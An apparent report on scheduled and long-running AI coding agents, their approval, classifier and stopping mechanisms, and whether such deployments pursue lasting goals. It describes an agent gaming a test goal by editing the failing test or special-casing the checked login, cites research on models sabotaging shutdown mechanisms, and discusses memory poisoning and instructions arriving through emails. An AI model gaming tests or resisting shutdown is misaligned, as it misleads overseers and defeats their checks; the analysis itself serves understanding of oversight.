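The memory tool is probably the most important difference from routines. Cursor turns it on by default and stores the agent's notes separately from the repository. In the library port, the agent could record on Monday that it had opened a pull request for retries and how it had designed them. On Tuesday it could read the note, but it would still need to check the pull request on GitHub because the note might be out of date.

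Memory can also preserve mistakes. Cursor warns that untrusted input can lead to misleading or malicious memories that affect future runs. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports might save a false claim and rely on it for weeks. Users can view and edit memories, but they have to remember to check them. The agent can also delete memories it considers outdated.

In some Cursor automations, one trigger leads to several runs of the same agent, so counting triggers would understate the number of runs. Cursor says its API doesn't indicate which run is the last, and suggests that software waiting for a result keep checking for ten minutes after the latest run ends. It warns that another run could still start after that.

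Cursor also lets team administrators run an automation under a service account, which belongs to the team rather than to any one member. The automation therefore depends less on one person than a Claude Code routine does, but it still stops if someone archives or deletes the service account.

### Scheduled deployments of Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for hosting agents that other companies build. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that scheduled deployments entered public beta on June 9. Companies can also use them for work other than coding. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce and financial company, for example, uses them to analyse spreadsheets and produce weekly or monthly reports.

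Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* explains that a developer chooses an agent, an environment, a schedule and an opening instruction. Each run starts a new session. The developer can attach a memory store to carry information between runs, whereas Cursor's memory is on by default.

The opening instruction can be a user message even though nobody types it when the run starts. Counting user messages would therefore be a poor way to measure how often people were present.

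Scheduled deployments can run as often as once a minute, compared with once an hour for routines, and an organisation can have up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic delays the start of each run by up to nine minutes to spread the load, and doesn't make up runs that a deployment missed while paused. A developer can cap spending, but the cap applies to each run, so an hourly deployment with a $20 cap could still spend about $480 a day.

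A scheduled deployment stays on one version of its agent. If a team corrects the agent's instructions on Monday, Tuesday's run will still use the old ones unless somebody updates the deployment too.

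## One-off tasks handed to cloud agents and background sessions

Many coding jobs need doing only once, and a developer can hand one to a cloud coding agent and review the result later.

### From a written task to a pull request

Suppose a developer wants a test for parseQueryString, a function in a web project. This is the sample task in Google's *Getting started* guide to Jules, but any of the main cloud agents could attempt it. In OpenAI's Codex, the developer chooses the repository and describes the test in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains what happens next.

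Codex creates a container (an isolated workspace on a remote machine) and copies the repository into it at the branch or commit the developer selected. It then runs a setup script that can access the internet and stored secrets such as passwords. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and by default the agent has no internet access.

The agent then runs terminal commands in a loop. Here it would probably read the function, write a test, run it and correct it if it failed. If the repository has an AGENTS.md file, the agent looks there for the project's test commands. When the agent stops, the developer sees a written answer and a diff of the lines it added and removed. The developer can then ask for changes or open a pull request for others to review.

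Without internet access, the agent is safer to leave unattended, but it can get stuck. If the setup script didn't install a package the test needs, the agent can't download it. The developer then has to correct the script or allow some access and try again.

### What each agent returns and what happens when it gets stuck

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, can open the pull request much earlier. When a developer assigns it an issue, it adds an eyes emoji and soon opens a draft pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, developers who start from GitHub's website can instead have Copilot work on a branch, and they can decide later whether to create a pull request.

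Each Copilot session can last at most 59 minutes, and users cannot extend this limit. Copilot can change only one repository per run and open only one pull request per task, so GitHub recommends splitting up larger jobs. GitHub warns that a session can look stuck for a while and then start moving again. If it stays stuck, it times out, and the developer can retry by unassigning and reassigning the issue. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

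Before Google's agent Jules writes any code, it copies the repository to a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a remote server), installs the project's dependencies, and writes a plan listing its intended steps and assumptions. The developer can correct the plan or approve it. If the developer has gone elsewhere, Jules eventually approves the plan itself on a timer, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. The developer therefore has to read the plan before the timer runs out to catch a misunderstanding in it.

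When a step fails, Jules retries it automatically, which may be enough to get past a brief network fault or a slow installation. Google's *Errors and failures* says that if several retries don't work, Jules marks the task as failed, logs the failed step and shows a red dot in the interface. Common causes include vague prompts and incomplete setup scripts, which the agent can't easily fix without the developer. A successful task leaves code changes and a log of how Jules made them.

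Cursor gives each of its agents a virtual machine with a full desktop. The agent can open the program it has changed, click through it as a user would, and attach screenshots and videos to the pull request. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, one agent can also work across several repositories and open a pull request in each. A reviewer may find a video of a working login page more useful than the agent saying that it works, although the video only shows what the agent chose to try.

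If automated checks fail on a pull request that a Cursor agent created, the agent can try to fix the failures. This currently works on team plans with GitHub's own checking service. Cursor's *Capabilities* gives a limit of 10 attempts per pull request. The agent does not try if a person has since added a commit, or if the same check was already failing on the code the agent started from.

Cursor's agents can also wait for events. A developer can ask an agent to "open a PR and keep CI green", where CI (continuous integration) means the automated checks on new code. The agent opens the pull request, ends its turn, and resumes in the same conversation when a check fails or a reviewer comments. These event subscriptions can last up to 180 days, so a task that a developer starts by hand can lead to months of runs triggered by events.

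### Background sessions and cloud tasks

A background session keeps running on the user's computer while the user does something else on it. A cloud task runs on a remote machine, so it also continues when the user's computer is off.

Codex can run threads locally or in the cloud. A local thread edits files on the developer's machine, and several threads can run at once. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises against letting two threads change the same files, and recommends pausing long-running work before losing the connection and resuming it later. A cloud thread doesn't need the developer's machine or its connection.

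The names are confusing because Cursor's cloud agents used to be called Background Agents, and GitHub says its cloud agent works "in the background". The same tool can also run either locally or in the cloud. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's command-line tool could run in a restricted area of the developer's machine or, with the "--cloud" option, in a temporary Linux environment that GitHub hosts.

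Cloud tasks are more likely than background sessions to be unattended. Someone running a background session is often still at the keyboard and may notice a question from the agent, which is unlikely once they have closed the laptop.

Cursor warns that its "Move to Cloud" command transfers the conversation but not uncommitted edits, so the cloud agent could read a discussion of a function that doesn't exist in its copy of the code. By contrast, when a developer delegates a task from a local machine to Codex, OpenAI includes the current state of the files.

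### How goal modes keep an agent working

A coding agent normally stops when it judges the work done or has a result to report. If it stops too early, the developer has to tell it to continue. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends goal mode to people who keep typing messages like "Keep going" and "Now check the tests". In goal mode, the developer states an end condition once, and the agent keeps working across turns until that condition is met.

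According to Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026), OpenAI added a /goal command to the command-line version of Codex on April 30, 2026 and made it generally available on May 21. Claude Code also has a /goal command, but it checks the condition differently.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that Claude Code uses the completion condition as the first instruction, so Claude starts work at once. After every turn, a smaller and faster model (by default one from Anthropic's Haiku series) checks the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.

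Anthropic calls each of these stretches a turn, even though no human message comes between them. A developer who typed one line could return to find Claude had taken 40 turns. The command doesn't change what Claude may do without asking, so Claude can still get stuck waiting for permission if the developer hasn't allowed the necessary actions in advance.

The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a test result or an empty bug queue.

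In Codex, the model doing the work also decides when the work is complete. Its instructions require it to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files and test output, before it marks a goal complete. As part of this check, it can open a file or rerun a test, which Claude Code's evaluator cannot do. But if it misunderstood the task, it may well repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the result. A separate evaluator is more likely to notice the mistake, provided it is visible in the conversation.

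Neither guide includes an error rate for its check. If ordinary software can test the condition, a Stop hook is probably a safer choice in Claude Code. The hook can run the developer's own script whenever Claude is about to finish, and the script can run the tests itself and keep Claude working if any fail.

### When the condition can never be met

If Claude Code's evaluator determines that a goal is impossible, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure with the reason. Claude Code also stops the loop if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, but the goal stays set for when the developer returns. If the credit balance runs out, Claude Code clears the goal.

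These checks could all miss an agent that keeps editing files and running tests without getting closer to meeting the condition. The evaluator would keep returning "not yet met", and Claude would keep using tools. A developer can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but this isn't a fixed limit because the evaluator also assesses that clause from the conversation.

Codex can stop pursuing a goal when it reaches a token budget. It should then stop substantive work, summarise its progress and say what is blocking it. OpenAI distinguishes this outcome from completion. A budget is a more dependable limit than an evaluator's verdict because the software only has to count tokens, but it may stop a run that was about to succeed.

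Codex also stops when it needs something from the user, and it doesn't continue automatically after a turn in which it used no tools. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode*, lists a separate "unmet" status for goals blocked by something the agent cannot resolve. OpenAI suggests stating in the goal what Codex should report if it gets stuck, including what it tried and what it needs next.

### A worked example: "all tests pass"

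One of Anthropic's sample goals is that all the tests in a project's login code pass and that the lint step, an automatic check for style problems and simple errors, finds none. Suppose a project has 40 such tests and two fail, one because of a misspelled name. The other checks that the program rejects an expired login.

In the first turn, Claude corrects the spelling and runs the tests again. The output shows 39 passes and one failure, so the evaluator returns "not yet met" and identifies the expired-login test. In the second turn, Claude finds that the program compares times from two time zones. Claude fixes the comparison and runs both checks. The output now shows 40 passes and a clean lint step, and the evaluator returns "met".

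Claude could also get 40 passes by changing the last test so that it passes when the program accepts an expired login. The evaluator would correctly find that the condition holds as written, but the program would still let people in with expired logins, and the test that exposed the fault would no longer detect it.

Anthropic advises developers to include constraints, and gives "no other test file is modified" as an example. That wording wouldn't help here if it let Claude edit the file containing the failing test. A better condition would forbid changes to any test file and require Claude to show the evaluator a list of the files it changed.

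Even then, Claude could add code that rejects only the one expired login used in the test. All 40 tests would pass and the test files would be untouched, but other expired logins would still work, so somebody still needs to read the code before merging it.

The tests might also contradict each other. If one requires logins to expire after 30 minutes and another requires the same logins to last an hour, no correct program can pass both. Ideally, the agent reports the conflict so that a person can decide which test is wrong. But if the goal doesn't forbid changing the tests, the agent can make that decision itself and edit one of them to meet the condition.

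### The longest documented runs

SiliconANGLE reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had seen GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, work independently for more than seven hours at a time. That autumn, Anthropic announced that a Claude Sonnet model had coded for more than 30 hours in internal tests. According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, one of those runs produced an 11,000-line chat application similar to Slack.

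Makers and their customers have since described longer jobs, with varying detail about what people did.

| Source | Task | Duration | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* | Build a design tool from an empty repository | About 25 hours | Wrote a detailed specification first; did not interrupt |
| Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) | Restructure a login and permissions system | 25 hours | Approved a plan first |
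| Cursor | Build a mobile app from an existing web app | 30 hours | Approved a plan first |
| Cursor | Build a chat platform connected to an existing tool | 36 hours | Approved a plan first |
| Cursor | Build a web browser with hundreds of agents | Close to a week | Set the goal; did not intervene during the run |
| Cursor | Move Cursor's own code from one web framework to another | More than three weeks | Still had to review the result carefully |

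The plan approvals in the table come from Cursor's general description of its long-running agents. On the same page, Zack Jackson, who works on the software tool Rspack, says he can start a 52-hour task, leave it alone and return to a pull request with 151,000 lines of code. He doesn't have to supervise the run, but a reviewer then has a very large change to understand.

Hundreds of agents worked on the browser project at once, so it shouldn't count as a single agent working for a week. Cursor says that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, which suggests that agents joined along the way. Together they wrote more than a million lines. Fortune (2026) reported that the project ran for the week without human intervention.

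People heavily shaped some of these runs before they began. For the design tool, an OpenAI employee prepared files with the specification, a plan divided into milestones and instructions for carrying it out. Codex ran tests after each milestone and had to fix any failures before continuing. It also kept a status file, so the employee could leave for hours and still find out what had happened. Codex used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The employee described the result as testable, but not perfect or ready for production.

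The files also gave Codex a lasting record of the task. When a long run produces more text than the model can read at once, Codex summarises earlier work and discards some details. The employee credits the written specification and plan with preventing Codex from drifting from the original aim. OpenAI has since introduced, with its GPT-6 Astra model, a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve earlier context.

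Preparation matters more as runs get longer, because an agent can build on an early mistake for hours. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Kaji of Rakuten says that with earlier models, one wrong assumption at the start could waste a run meant to last five hours or a full day. Kaji believes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, reduces this risk by checking its own work. Anthropic published this account to promote the model, so it is weak evidence of how often the checks succeed.

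Anthropic says the newer Fable 5.2 can handle loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, or agents that it directs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* doesn't give the task or exact duration of any such run, so the claims are hard to compare with the examples in the table. The companies also chose which runs to publicise, and a 36-hour success is little evidence of how long agents usually work or how many similar attempts failed.

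## What objective persists after the user leaves

After Claude opens its pull request for the 2 a.m. bug fix, no model works on the developer's bugs until the next session starts almost a day later. The developer's objective persists in the meantime because a saved prompt and a schedule will start that session. An objective here is whatever the stored instruction directs the system to achieve, whether or not the model has that goal itself or the user still wants it.

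### What remains when the model stops

Up to four things can remain between runs. The first is the instruction, which is the saved prompt. The second is the trigger, the rule that starts a run, such as "every night at 2 a.m." The third is the state carried over from earlier runs, such as last night's pull request. The fourth is the authority to act, which consists of the permissions and connected accounts that let the next run change something outside its own session.

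Some parts of a scheduled task can remain after others are removed or stop working. A developer who pauses a routine's schedule keeps its prompt and connectors. Deleting the routine removes the prompt and the trigger, but its pull requests stay on GitHub, where another agent could pick them up. If the developer's GitHub connection expires, the prompt and schedule remain, but Claude can't reach the code. Deleting a ChatGPT task that reads email presumably doesn't disconnect Gmail, since users manage that connection elsewhere in the settings.

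Authority is probably the easiest of these to forget. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, a routine can use every tool in its connectors, including tools that write data, without asking for permission during the run. Its Slack messages and Linear tickets come from the user's own accounts. The user granted that access once, and the software can't detect whether they would grant it again. A developer who moves to another team may no longer have a legitimate reason to change the old team's code, but the routine will keep proposing changes under their name until someone removes the access.

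### How objectives end

One way to classify these objectives is to ask what fact would show that the work is over.

| Kind of objective | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A single result | A test for one function | The test exists and works |
| A condition to watch for | News that a parcel has arrived | The parcel arrives |
| A process kept up indefinitely | Documentation that matches the code | Nothing in the work itself |
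| An open mandate to find useful work | Looking for ways to help the user | Nothing, and nobody has specified the next job either |

In an example from Anthropic, a weekly routine looks through the pull requests merged since its last run, finds documentation that describes the old behaviour, and proposes corrections. Claude can finish each correction, but keeping the documentation accurate is an ongoing task because the code will keep changing.

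The kind of objective depends on the wording of the instruction, and the product's label for the feature is a poor guide to it. OpenAI would call both the parcel alert and Android Authority's watch for security patches monitoring tasks. But the parcel alert is finished once the parcel arrives, while the security watch has no natural end because a software project can always release another patch.

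Indefinite processes also differ in whether they maintain something from one run to the next. Each news briefing is separate, so Tuesday's does nothing to complete Monday's, while the documentation routine maintains a state that can get better or worse between runs.

With an open mandate, the agent also chooses what to work on. Claude Code's loop is a limited version of this when it runs without a prompt, because Claude looks for new work only when nothing else is pending.

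### The argument that a deployment has a lasting goal

A prompt that stays on file is not very remarkable. The more interesting claim is about the whole deployment, meaning the model together with the saved prompt, schedule, files and accounts around it. On this view the deployment has a lasting goal even if no session runs for more than an hour. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

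1. A stored instruction starts runs without the user.
2. Each run chooses means to the instruction's end.
3. Later runs build on earlier ones.
4. So the system pursues one objective across separate contexts.

In trigger-started runs, the trigger starts the run without the user, and the instruction only supplies the assignment. This is weak evidence that the system has a goal. Cron has started backup scripts for decades with nobody at the keyboard, and few people would say that a backup script has a goal. Users also start many of the longest runs themselves, as when a developer hands Codex a 25-hour job.

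Unlike cron, these deployments let the model choose how to carry out a task, though the amount of choice varies. The model has almost nothing to decide when it reminds a user to buy groceries, but when a routine responds to a surge of errors, it decides nearly everything between the alert and the proposed fix.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot et al., 2025) tested something close to this premise. It measured what models could do on small subtasks, then checked whether they fully used those abilities when pursuing a larger goal. Most did not. Today's models are far more capable and may well fall short by less, but the study shows that a model can have an instruction and the ability to carry it out, and still leave part of that ability unused.

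Claude must also interpret the objective anew in each run. If the prompt is to take "the top bug", Claude might choose the bug with the highest priority in one session and the first one on the page in the next. In practice, the objective can shift from night to night even if the wording stays the same for a year. Switching the routine to a new model may shift it further.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that later runs build on earlier ones. One way to test this for a given task is to ask how much worse the next run would be if everything earlier runs left behind were erased. A news briefing might repeat a story. Anthropic's sample routine for sorting new bug reports each weeknight would lose track of which reports are new, but could recover with little more than a date. The library port would be much worse off, because Tuesday's limit on retries is useless without Monday's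 retry code.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't show that a deployment is pursuing an outcome. Its runs could build on earlier runs without working toward one, as diary entries do. If it is pursuing an outcome, its later runs should also respond when that outcome becomes less likely.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sharper version of this test: agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A person walking to a shop fits this definition because they would take another street if the usual one no longer led there, whereas a rock rolling downhill would do nothing differently if rolling had other consequences.

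Suppose a colleague accidentally deletes the retry code from the Go library. The library port only translates newly merged Python changes, so Claude could easily leave the gap alone unless the next change happens to involve retries. Suppose instead that the company uses a nightly routine that tells Claude to compare the two libraries and fix any difference. That night's session would find that the code is missing and propose it again, even with no record of Monday's conversation.

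The nightly comparison therefore steers towards an outcome in a way that the port does not, although both serve the same purpose and use the same model. The comparison doesn't need notes from earlier runs, because each session can measure how far apart the two libraries are.

This persistence is useful if the colleague deleted the retry code by accident. If the colleague removed it on purpose, the routine would still propose restoring it, possibly night after night.

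### Whether only the scheduler persists

The main objection is that only the scheduler persists between runs. It stores a time and a piece of text and has no way to check whether a bug has been fixed, so it has no aim of its own. Claude has an aim, but only while a session is running. Each session starts with the prompt and a fresh copy of the code, and Claude's working context may not show that hundreds of sessions came before.

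This describes the parts fairly, but it doesn't settle what they do together. A hospital patient can finish a week of antibiotics without any nurse staying all week, because each shift reads the chart and gives the next dose. We would still say the ward treated the patient, even though every nurse went home. Files, tickets and saved results can serve the same purpose as the chart.

The comparison makes the AI deployment look somewhat better than it is, because nurses know that another shift is coming and can notice when the chart is wrong, while a session may be able to do neither. But sessions can move the same outcome forward without knowing about each other, as long as each one leaves the world in a state from which the next can continue.

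The objection would also apply within a single long session, where a language model typically produces each step by reading the text so far, including the record of its own earlier actions. If starting from a written record rules out a continuing objective, then Codex had no continuing objective while it built a design tool for 25 hours, which would be strange. The difference between one session and several is in how much information carries over, since a session's full history usually holds far more than a ticket or a pull request.

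The objection is factually wrong for some products because they don't start each run fresh. Codex's thread automations return to the same conversation, and a Cursor agent waiting for test failures resumes where it left off.

A sceptic can still say that the goal is the user's and that the deployment carries it out, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm for someone. That seems right for most of these features, and it is compatible with the argument's conclusion, which is only that the system pursues one objective, whoever's objective it is. But a thermostat has only one way to warm the room, which the person who set it knows, while an agent may find means that the user never considered and keep using them after the user has lost interest in the result.

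So the argument holds only for some deployments. In the nightly comparison of two libraries, any session can detect a shortfall and reduce it, but the news briefing just repeats an instruction and makes no progress toward a larger outcome.

### Why it doesn't follow that the model wants the outcome

None of this shows that Claude wants the two libraries to match. If the developer replaces the prompt tonight with one about retiring the Go library, tomorrow's session will start from the new assignment. Old notes could still lead it back to the earlier objective, especially in a product with a memory tool, but they are outside the model and the user can delete them. If the model itself wanted the libraries to match, we should see signs of that more widely, for instance in sessions where nobody had mentioned them.

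This also doesn't mean that the model would resist being stopped. Users usually delete a routine when no session is running, so no model is active to resist, and the deletion prevents future runs.

A separate concern is that models may resist interruption during a run. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested models on simple tasks, with a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished. Several leading models of the time sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, even when explicitly told to leave it alone. The tests did not involve schedules or standing instructions that lasted for months. If the behaviour carries over to deployed agents, it comes from how a model handles its current task, and a scheduler would only give it more occasions to occur.

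Some features give the model some control over whether work continues. Claude can choose when a loop next repeats, and Codex can schedule future work for itself. A model that valued its own continuation would have more opportunity to act on that here than in an ordinary chat. But a model would also need these features to do the user's task, so using them is only weak evidence that it values its own continuation.

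### A package, a feature flag, a finance update and a shared task

Even OpenAI's package alert, which seems the easiest case because it has an obvious end, depends on what ChatGPT finds in Gmail rather than on whether the user has the parcel. If the courier marks a parcel as delivered but leaves it at the wrong house, the task may stop too early. If the parcel went missing and no email ever arrived, ChatGPT would check every hour, or 168 times a week, until the user stopped the task or OpenAI paused it for inactivity.

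The alert is also a poor example of a system that steers, because ChatGPT's checks don't affect the parcel's delivery. ChatGPT's objective is to inform the user, which takes one message.

One of Anthropic's sample commands tells Claude to open a cleanup pull request "in 2 weeks" and remove a feature flag, which is a switch that lets a team turn a new feature on or off without releasing new code. The flag is no longer needed once the feature is working for everyone. Claude converts "in 2 weeks" into an exact time and confirms it with the developer before saving the task.

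Suppose customers report crashes a week later. The team uses the flag to turn the feature off and postpones the launch, but nobody remembers the scheduled job. When the job runs, Claude starts a session, finds the flag and prepares a change to remove it, which would normally mean keeping the new feature and deleting the old code. A reviewer who merged that change without checking would turn the broken feature on for every customer and remove the flag needed to turn it off again.

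Claude might notice the change of plan if the team recorded it in the repository. But if somebody turned the flag off in a separate service, the code could look the same as it did two weeks earlier. To guard against this, the developer could tell Claude in the prompt to remove the flag only if the feature has been on for all customers for a week, and otherwise to report back. The routine would then need access to wherever the team keeps that information.

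Under the classification above, this task's objective is a modest single result. The task runs in one session and carries no state, so the argument about lasting goals doesn't apply. Yet it shows more clearly than any recurring task how an instruction can stay in effect after the reason for it is gone. The developers didn't store their plan to launch, only a step that made sense under that plan.

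ChatGPT's weekly finance summary may serve an objective the user never had. OpenAI says that connecting a financial account may create a task called "Weekly finances update". People who had already connected an account may get a one-time notification when ChatGPT adds the task. OpenAI's help page explains why someone has received an update they didn't create, so the company evidently expects some users to be surprised.

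The user gave the authority by connecting a bank account, perhaps only to ask one question about last month's spending. OpenAI supplied the instruction and the weekly trigger. The process then runs indefinitely with the user's permission, although the user didn't request it.

The harm is probably slight. Many users may like the summary, and anyone who doesn't can pause or delete it from the Scheduled page. But the user never decided to set it up, as they usually would with a standing instruction. A count of active tasks would therefore include some that no user chose to create, and it would barely distinguish users who ignore the updates from those who rely on them.

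A shared link to a ChatGPT task contains a snapshot of the saved task. It leaves out the creator's chat history, saved memories, custom instructions, earlier results and app connections. The recipient can edit the snapshot before scheduling it, and ChatGPT then creates a separate task that uses the recipient's accounts.

If someone shares the package alert unchanged, "my package" in the recipient's copy means the recipient's package, so the same instruction now has a different objective. This could cause less obvious problems at work. A manager might schedule a weekly summary of "news about our main clients", relying on ChatGPT's memory of who those clients are. A colleague's copy wouldn't include that memory, and ChatGPT might use a different list of clients.

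A copy also starts without the original's history, so it may report developments that the creator heard about weeks ago. Later changes to the original don't reach existing copies, so they keep any mistake the creator has since corrected. Deleting the shared link doesn't stop them either. An objective can persist in other people's accounts after its creator has abandoned it, and the creator can't withdraw it.

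Workspace agents instead keep an objective that a team shares. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once, uses together and improves over time. A correction to a shared agent should reach everyone who uses it. But the objective no longer depends on any one person's interest, and each member may assume that someone else still wants the work done.

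### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's dots can work towards an assigned goal or look for work on their own. According to OpenAI's launch notes, a dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and can bring results to the user for review. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot has its own browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

OpenAI first released dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one reason was the amount of computing dots need. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, crediting improvements in efficiency.

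Some of OpenAI's examples fit the ordinary classes. A scientist could have a dot add new laboratory data to a paper as results come in. That might take months and many stretches of work, but the objective is still a single result, because the paper will eventually be finished. A developer could have a dot collect feedback from an app's users and write fixes in response, a process with no natural end.

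In both examples the user picks the goal and the dot works out the steps. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* says users can see whether each activity is in progress, scheduled or completed. A dot also keeps its memory between conversations, so the argument for a lasting goal applies to a dot with a month-long assignment about as well as it does anywhere.

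A dot also keeps running when it has no assignment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes "proactive research", in which the dot reads the user's connected apps in the background. In this mode, OpenAI limits the dot to read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control a browser or computer.

In OpenAI's example, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot found the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Nobody had told it to look for unpaid work. Its search produced the specific objective of invoicing this publication, which became the user's own only when he agreed to it. Until then, the dot had only the open mandate that OpenAI had built into the product.

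Although the agent never stops and chooses its own jobs, it is in one respect among the weakest cases of an AI with a lasting goal. "Find ways to help" is so general that it would fit an invoice, a restaurant booking or a warning about a calendar clash, so knowing it makes it very little easier to predict what the dot will do next. There is also no way to measure how much helping remains to be done, as there is for a session working on two mismatched libraries. The mandate lasts as long as the user keeps the dot, but each objective that comes out of it may last only an afternoon.

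An open mandate also makes it harder to tell where an objective came from. An agent that looks for work in someone's inbox will find it mostly in text that other people wrote. An email that reads "please send your invoice" may be a useful reminder or a fraud. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an automatic check on each action proposed by Grok Bot, a similar agent. The check considers what the user asked for in their own messages and doesn't count text from an email or a web page as a request. The agent can still learn from the email that an invoice is due, but the email doesn't authorise it to send one.

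Other people may also need the result. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, imagines a supplier emailing an office manager that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's agent may well spot the change and tell the manager, but colleagues who planned to cut costs before the renewal may never hear of it. Reynar's company sells a product meant to solve this problem, so the example is hardly neutral. Still, it makes a fair point that when a personal agent's mandate is to be "useful", that means useful to its owner.

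Meta announced a very similar agent, Muse, on September 8, three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse "proactively helps with people’s goals and suggests ideas". It runs on a dedicated virtual machine that also holds the user's data, and people talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. The two agents are similar enough that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, accidentally called dots "Muse" in an interview, according to the Indian Express.

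Meta's phrase covers two of the classes. Helping with a stated goal, such as planning a trip, leads to a single result. Suggesting ideas is an open mandate that the company supplied, as with dots. OpenAI puts more emphasis on finished work that arrives "sometimes before you even think to ask", whereas a suggestion leaves the work undone until the user accepts it. The difference may be only in marketing, because the two agents have similar limits. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that it needs approval for sensitive actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. A dot follows built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own.

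## Who can approve or stop a task when its user is absent

When an agent needs approval to do something, such as send an email, and the user is away, the product can make the task wait or settle the question another way. OpenAI makes ChatGPT's tasks wait. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code's routines to run without asking, within limits the user had set, and has since added a second model that checks what Claude is about to do.

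### ChatGPT waits for the user

Suppose a small shop has ChatGPT check its inbox every hour and answer customers who ask about late orders. A customer writes at 6 p.m. on Friday, and ChatGPT drafts a reply. If OpenAI requires approval before ChatGPT sends it, the task pauses, and the owner doesn't return until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

The pause seems to apply to the whole task, because OpenAI tells users whose task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval. If so, a pending approval for one person's order would also leave other customers who wrote on Saturday without an answer.

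The owner sees the exact reply and its recipient before the email is sent, which settings chosen in advance don't allow. This matters because a promise of a refund is hard to take back. But the delay can make the approval less useful. By Monday the parcel may have arrived, and the owner has to notice that Friday's draft is now wrong.

Some products let the user approve an action once for all later runs. In Mistral's scheduled tasks, a user can choose "Always allow" for particular actions in a connected service. Claude Code's desktop tasks offer the same choice and list the saved approvals on each task's page, where the user can revoke them. This check is weaker than it looks because the approval also covers actions the user hasn't seen. If a shop owner reads one good reply and then always allows "send email", the task can later send a bad reply without further approval.

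Some connector tools require approval every time they are used, so a desktop task that uses one stalls on every run. Anthropic says the desktop app may skip a run if an earlier one hasn't finished. A stalled run probably counts as unfinished, so an approval request left unanswered on Monday could also cause the app to skip Tuesday's run.

### Limits set in advance

In July 2026, Anthropic relied on the user's choice of repositories, network access, connectors and permitted branches to limit what a routine could do.

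The case for this design is that nightly work finishes by morning under the same limits that apply during the day. For code, a person can still check the result before merging the pull request. Reading one finished change is probably a better use of a developer's attention than approving dozens of commands.

The drawback is that the user has to foresee what could go wrong, and the available limits are coarse. In the default environment, Anthropic blocks sites outside a standard list of software and cloud services. But connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the network limit doesn't affect it. A developer could restrict the network carefully and still leave Claude able to send email in their name through a connector they forgot to remove.

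Anthropic has loosened the limit on branches since July. It used to restrict Claude to branches beginning with "claude/" unless the user lifted the restriction for a repository. Now the prompt alone can send Claude to another branch, and Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch protection rules for firmer control. For routines on Anthropic's servers, GitHub applies those rules according to the user's connected access, so a rule that the user can bypass won't stop the routine either. The protection is therefore weakest for senior developers and administrators, whose routines can do the most damage.

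Codex automations usually refuse an action outside their limits instead of waiting for approval, because OpenAI runs them with a policy of never asking for it if the organisation permits that policy. In read-only mode, attempts to edit files fail. In the next mode up, Codex can edit files inside the project but not outside it. With full access, it can change files, run commands and use the network without asking, and OpenAI warns that this carries elevated risk. If an organisation forbids the never-ask policy, its automations could presumably stall on approval requests when nobody is there to answer.

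GitHub leaves more of the checking until after the run. According to *About Copilot automations*, the user chooses the tools Copilot may use, and GitHub attributes any resulting pull request to that user. The user therefore can't approve it, so if the repository requires an approval before merging, someone else has to review the change. GitHub also holds back automated workflows on the pull request until someone with write access approves them.

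### A second model in the user's place

A new routine session in Anthropic's cloud now normally starts in auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks actions) reviews much of what would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks production deployments and stops Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. It lets Claude push changes to any ordinary branch of its working repository, including the default branch, so if the saved prompt tells Claude to push its fixes straight there, GitHub's rules may be the only thing that can stop it.

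When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In a routine, the question stays open in the run's session until somebody answers, and Anthropic gives no deadline. So a routine can get stuck overnight, which the July design was meant to prevent.

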